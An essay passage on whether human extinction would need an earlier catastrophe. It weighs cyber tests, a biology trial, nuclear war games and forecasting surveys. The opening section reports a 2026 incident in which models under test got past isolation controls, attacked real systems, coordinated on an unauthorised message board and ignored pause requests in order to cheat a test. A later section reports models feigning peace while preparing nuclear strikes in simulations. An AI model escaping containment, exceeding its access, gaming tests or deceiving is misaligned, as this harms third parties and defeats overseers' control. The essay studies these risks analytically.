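AISI told the models in the cyber ranges to attack, but in July 2026 OpenAI's models attacked real systems that nobody had told them to attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing several models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. The models got around controls that should have isolated them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained limited private data. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its own customers' data or its products.

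Wijk and Cotra, of the research non-profit METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating its models' behaviour and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

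The agents were mostly trying to cheat on the test. During the incident, 93% of the tasks they discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed the scoring system would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days, which didn't improve their scores.

For the first stage of extinction, the most worrying part of the incident is that the AI had such an ordinary motive, passing a test. An AI doesn't need to hate people to do large-scale damage, so it could plausibly cause a first catastrophe by accident. It is much harder to see how that motive would lead an AI to search remote islands for survivors. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that an AI could cause a first catastrophe than that it would go on to kill everyone who survived.

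It also shows how long unwanted coordination can go unnoticed. An agent left the first message in mid-May. An internal team saw some of the activity later that month, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't understand its significance. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

However, the agents got in each other's way and sometimes ignored requests to pause. They also relied completely on OpenAI's computers. In early July, their activity overloaded a service they were using, and OpenAI's staff had to rebuild it. When the company discovered the intrusion, it began shutting down the tests. The incident shows that software can be very good at breaking into systems and still depend on people to keep its own machines running. But the agents weren't trying to survive without people, so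 we can't tell from this how an AI that was trying to do so would fare.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, says it might be the last one people get. If so, people may have less chance to correct their mistakes before a catastrophe.

### Biology in a real laboratory

AI models now outperform experts on some written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. These tests don't measure whether a person can carry out a model's advice in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested this with 153 novices, who attempted laboratory tasks relevant to both medicine and misuse.

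Of the participants with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with AI and five without, so chance could easily account for the difference. A rough 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the success rate by more than three-quarters to nearly tripling it.

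The trial gives no sign that AI in mid-2025 made novices much more dangerous, but it can't rule out a substantial effect. The models it tested are more than a year old, and there appears to be no published trial of 2026 models that is comparable. Later models might give better advice, but novices' lack of practical skill might still hold them back.

State laboratories and well-funded groups may be a greater worry than novices. They would already have staff trained in basic technique, so AI could help them with design and planning, a kind of help that a trial of beginners can't measure.

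A novice who completed every task would still be far from causing a global catastrophe. The pathogen would have to spread easily among people and kill many of them, and public health measures would have to fail. To cause extinction directly, the pathogen would also have to reach the most isolated communities.

### AI in simulated nuclear crises

Bad advice from an AI might be enough to start a nuclear war with existing weapons. Researchers have tested how language models behave in war games, partly because governments could use such models to summarise intelligence, predict an enemy's moves or recommend actions.

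In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played both sides of simulated nuclear crises. The models signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack, and reasoned about what their opponents believed. One model was fairly passive in open-ended games but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat by a deadline. According to *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the simulations lasted more than 300 turns, and every model readily crossed the nuclear threshold.

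Earlier models behaved similarly. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which five models went through a simulated 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiation to starting a conflict. All five were prone to sudden escalation, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and that changes to the scenario significantly affected their responses.

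These results are a good reason not to let a language model decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. They are weaker evidence about the chance of war, because nobody dies in a simulation and a model may treat it as a game to win. The change in behaviour under a deadline also suggests that the results depend heavily on the rules of the simulation. Payne ran all his simulations in English, and *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* investigates whether prompts in other languages, such as Japanese, lead to more restraint.

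If a model only gives advice, officials still have to act on it, and they may distrust it or have other sources of information. But even a small effect could matter over a long period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious nuclear crisis happens once a decade and that AI advice turns one such crisis in a hundred into a war that would not otherwise have happened. The added risk of war would be about 0.1% a year, or 9.5% over a century. AI could also reduce the risk, for example by helping officials recognise a false alarm.

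If AI advice started a nuclear war, the AI would play no further part in what happened to the survivors. Even the worst famine simulation left many people with food, so extinction would still require a later threat or a failure to recover.

### From a successful test to a global catastrophe

At $168 each, ten thousand attacks like the one on Zero Energy would cost about $1.7 million. The real cost would probably be higher, because an attacker would have to get into each network and deal with its defenders, but cost alone might not stop a determined group. Keeping enough systems broken for long enough to kill hundreds of millions of people would be harder than paying for the attacks.

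The harm from sustained attacks on infrastructure depends largely on how quickly people repair the damage. Suppose that each week an attacker disables 5% of the working power networks and engineers restore half of the broken ones. The share of networks that are down eventually settles at about 9%. If the engineers can restore only 5% of the broken networks a week, the same rate of attack leaves half of all networks down, which could cause a famine.

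Cyber tests measure only how well AI can attack. They don't show how well engineers could run equipment by hand, whether different countries' systems share the same weaknesses, or how quickly defenders would use AI to find and fix those weaknesses. Without knowing these things, it is very hard to estimate the probability of global catastrophe from a success rate on a cyber range.

Causing extinction would be much harder still. Even if the whole world lost its industrial farming supplies, subsistence farmers would be among the least affected, and an AI that could only attack computers would have no obvious way to reach them.

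However, cyber ranges may model a damaged world better than an intact one. After a pandemic, many security staff and engineers might be dead or at home, and there might be nobody to install updates, while the data centres could still be working. An attack whose damage an intact society would repair within days might then cut off power and food for months. This supports the contributory version of the claim, at least for a mild collapse, since survivors of a deeper one might have no networks left to attack.

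### Running industry without people

An attacker can succeed by finding one weakness that the defenders missed, but a power station or chip factory may eventually stop running if there is one essential job that nobody can do. If a power supply needed 50 kinds of repair, and robots had an independent 98% chance of mastering each, they would have about a 36% chance of mastering all 50. An AI could improve these odds by designing simpler equipment or keeping spares, but it would have to do so before it lost human help.

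Some factories already run without workers for long stretches. The Japanese company Fanuc has for years used robots to make other robots, and parts of its production run unattended for weeks at a time. But such factories still depend on the wider economy, because people supply the parts and electricity and repair the machines when they fail.

Chip production is harder to automate completely. ASML's most advanced chip-printing machines contain about 100,000 parts, and the company's engineers help customers keep them running. Chip factories also need very pure chemicals and a steady supply of spare parts from specialised firms in several countries. Automating one factory would still leave its suppliers dependent on people.

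None of the cyber results shows that AI can do this work. A model that finishes Cooling Tower can attack a simulated industrial network, which is much easier than keeping a real plant running for years. The biology trial gives reason not to assume that technical knowledge easily becomes practical skill, even for people, who can already work with their hands.

More direct evidence would be a group of machines that ran a power station, repaired its equipment and made replacement parts for a year without anyone entering the site. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated this, let alone for a whole supply chain that includes chips.

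A hostile AI might not need the whole chain, though. If a tenth of its chips failed each year and it couldn't replace them, about 35% would still work after ten years. That might give it enough time to kill a small, weakened population if it also had robots and reliable power. Solar panels can last for decades, but cables, batteries and cooling systems would need repairs much sooner.

An earlier catastrophe could therefore help the AI by leaving fewer people to find before its machines wore out, if robots could already do enough of the work when the catastrophe struck. Progress in software doesn't determine how soon robots will be able to do that much.

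## What forecasters say about catastrophe and extinction

Nobody can calculate the probability of human extinction from cyber range scores or the number of factories that run without workers, but some researchers have asked people to estimate it directly. The useful surveys for the question of staged extinction ask about catastrophe and extinction separately, because comparing the two answers shows how likely people think humanity is to survive a catastrophe.

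### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran such a survey as a tournament from June to October 2022. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. Superforecasters are people with strong records on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. FRI recruited the experts by advertising and by approaching university departments and organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so the experts may have worried more about extinction than other people in their fields.

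Participants first made forecasts alone and then discussed them in teams. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a plan in which the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would bring the two groups together. The forecasts in the 2025 article date from 2022.

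Forecasting tournaments normally reward accuracy, but forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades, and nobody could score them after human extinction. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) list slow feedback among the reasons ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly. For questions beyond 2030, FRI therefore used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted the answers of other experts and superforecasters and earned higher scores for more accurate predictions. FRI also gave prizes for well-argued written explanations.

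Reciprocal scoring rewards people for knowing what others think, which may or may not correlate with being right about extinction. People with higher scores tended to give lower estimates of risk. But Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with FRI, notes that the superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting each other. They are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

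### How often a catastrophe would kill everyone

FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. This definition of extinction is a little broader than the death of every human, because it would include a war that left 4,000 survivors, even if their descendants repopulated the Earth.

Humanity could not fall from eight billion to 5,000 by 2100 without more than half of all living people dying in at least one five-year period. Every extinction in the tournament's sense is therefore also a catastrophe, so dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives the probability of extinction given a catastrophe.

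For AI, the superforecasters' median estimates were 0.38% for extinction by 2100 and 2.13% for catastrophe. Dividing the first by the second implies that they expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction. The table repeats the calculation for the other causes. The experts in each row are specialists in that risk, except in the row for all causes, which covers every expert in the tournament.

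| Cause | Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Implied chance of extinction given catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | Experts | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | Experts | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
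| All causes | Experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |
| All causes | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |

The ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk is higher for AI than for nuclear weapons in both groups, almost ten times as high among superforecasters and nearly four times as high among experts. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but only a fifth as likely to cause extinction. This fits the idea that AI is the main exception to the claim that extinction would need an earlier catastrophe. But the exception is limited, because even the AI experts' medians imply that humanity would survive three-quarters of AI catastrophes.

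The written arguments help to explain the difference. On nuclear war, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that participants expected most weapons to fall on the Northern Hemisphere and thought nobody would target the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. Many argued similarly that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill millions of people in remote places. One team observed that two million people live in the Sahara. Another thought that an AI would have no more reason to wipe out remote tribes than to wipe out raccoons. But others replied that an AI might kill people without having to find them, by using up resources they need or making the planet too cold to live on.

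Experts and superforecasters also disagreed about different aspects of AI and nuclear risk. Experts gave nearly six times the superforecasters' probability of an AI catastrophe, but the two groups' ratios of extinction to catastrophe probability were close, at 25% and 18%. They therefore disagreed mostly about whether an AI catastrophe would happen. For nuclear weapons, the experts' probability was double the superforecasters' for catastrophe and more than seven times as high for extinction. FRI suggests that the groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of nuclear conflict. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that even a global war would.

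The nuclear ratios look rather high next to the survival estimates. Both ratios fall within the 1–10% chance of extinction that Rodriguez gave for a war that kills 90% of people, but the tournament counts any war that kills at least 10% as a catastrophe. If one in five nuclear catastrophes killed at least 90% of people, and only those could end in extinction, the experts' medians would imply that about a third of those did.

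The experts' ratio for engineered pathogens is 33%, the highest for any of the three causes, which complicates the case for singling out AI. However, only seven biorisk experts answered these questions, so each median is one person's answer. FRI feared that discussing the questions would spread dangerous ideas, so it left them out of the main tournament and asked them in a survey afterwards, where participants couldn't challenge each other's answers. The superforecasters, a much larger sample, put the ratio for pathogens slightly below the one for nuclear weapons.

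Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's informal 2008 survey, as reported by Hadshar, gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people by 2100 and a 5% chance that it would cause extinction, which implies that any AI catastrophe of that size would kill everyone. In 2020 Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at 10% for AI and 0.1% for nuclear war. His figures cover more than extinction, so they can't be used to calculate the share of catastrophes that would end in extinction. Such estimates have long varied enormously, and one put the chance of extinction from AI by 2120 at 0.0005%.

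### What the ratios hide

The median forecast of extinction divided by the median forecast of catastrophe may not match any forecaster's opinion. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 20%, and the chance of extinction at 0.5%, 0.1% and 10% respectively. The medians are 10% and 0.5%, which give a ratio of 5%. But the first and third forecasters think half of all catastrophes would kill everyone, and the second thinks one in a hundred would. Finding out what the forecasters believed would require dividing each person's extinction estimate by their own catastrophe estimate.

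Medians also don't show the extremes. Some participants answered that the chance of extinction was exactly zero, and *Variation in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of how far the answers differed, excludes those zeros from its averages. The ratio also depends on which forecasters are included. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores, the ratio for AI was 4.8% instead of 18%. Among the top fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people, it was 8%, slightly above the nuclear experts' 6.9%.

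The extinction figures are probably less reliable than the catastrophe figures, because people are bad at expressing very small probabilities. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, makes this point in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. In a separate survey of the public, asking for odds such as "1 in 1,000" instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. An FRI employee, replying to a comment on the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible to this. Even so, anyone who wrote 0.01% because it felt like the smallest sensible answer would have inflated the ratio of extinction risk to catastrophe risk, especially for the causes least likely to kill everyone.

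### One catastrophe or two

These ratios don't show whether extinction would come from a single event or in stages, and sorting the risks by cause makes this even less clear. If a nuclear war weakened humanity and an engineered virus then killed the survivors, a forecaster could reasonably attribute the extinction to nuclear weapons, pathogens or both. Even single events can be hard to classify. Williams suggests that the biorisk experts may have been thinking of an AI releasing a pathogen, which could help explain why their estimates were so high compared with their answers about laboratory leaks and bioweapons.

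The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.47%, but their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. This gap could arise even if no forecaster expected causes to combine, because the medians for separate causes need not add up to the median for the total. For example, if three people each gave 1% to a different cause and zero to the others, the median for every cause would be zero, but the median total would be 1%.

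The totals are more useful for working out what the typical version of the claim would require. Suppose staged extinctions made up half of the superforecasters' 1% for extinction. Single blows would account for the other 0.5 percentage points. The superforecasters put the chance of any catastrophe at 9%, which leaves 8.5% for catastrophes with survivors. A later threat would have to kill those survivors before 2100 in about 6% of cases (0.5 out of 8.5). With the experts' totals of 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, the share would be about 18% (3 out of 17).

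These requirements are demanding because a catastrophe at a random time between 2022 and 2100 would leave an average of only 39 years for the later threat to arrive. In the earlier two-event example, the threat had only a 4.9% chance of arriving within a hundred years. The experts' figures in particular are hard to reconcile with the typical version unless the first catastrophe makes the later threat much more frequent. However, the 2100 deadline excludes many staged extinctions. If a war in 2090 led to extinction in 2150, the tournament would count only the catastrophe.

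The ratios may also grow over time partly because of the deadline. For AI, the superforecasters' medians imply a ratio of 1% by 2030, 4% by 2050 and 18% by 2100. The superforecasters probably expected later AI systems to be more capable of killing everyone. But a longer period also gives survivors more time to meet a second threat, which would produce the same figures.

Direct evidence would be forecasts of how likely extinction is after an earlier catastrophe that left survivors. Hadshar notes that the tournament had no conditional questions about AI extinction. A later survey included some, but they were conditional on a technology rather than an earlier catastrophe. When forecasters assumed that by 2070 cheap AI could fully replace human labour, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

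FRI's follow-up study addresses the question more directly. It brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI and asked which events by 2030 would change their minds. One group put the risk by 2100 at about 25%, and the other put it at 0.1%. For the more worried group, one of the most important events was a war of at least a year between major powers. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this may be because a war would speed up investment in AI.

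That is some support for the contributory version, from a small group selected for its concern about AI. But if a war sped up the development of an AI, that AI might be able to kill everyone even if the war had done no damage. The war might also kill less than a tenth of humanity, so it might not be a global catastrophe.

### How the forecasters have done since

Participants last updated their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The figures are the average probabilities each group had given to what happened.

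| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts are not necessarily more likely to be right about extinction, since they did worse than the superforecasters on some other subjects. They expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that current trends would continue.

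FRI also found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk. The early results therefore give little reason to prefer either column of extinction estimates. They do weaken the low estimates that depended on slow AI progress, such as those from several teams that argued deep learning would need a fundamental breakthrough first. But faster progress would presumably raise the chances of both an AI catastrophe and extinction, so it's unclear which way the ratio should move.

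In the follow-up study, the two groups largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30%, compared with the worried group's 40%. Those outcomes included extinction, but also cases in which AI halved the population and made life much worse for the survivors. Much of the dispute was about timing. Nothing that either group expected to learn by 2030 would have narrowed the gap between them by more than about one percentage point.

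More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but the extinction forecasts will stay almost untestable. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99% chance of surviving to 2100, and the experts gave it 94%. If humanity does survive, someone who had thought the two views equally plausible would raise the probability of the superforecasters' view only from 50% to about 51%.
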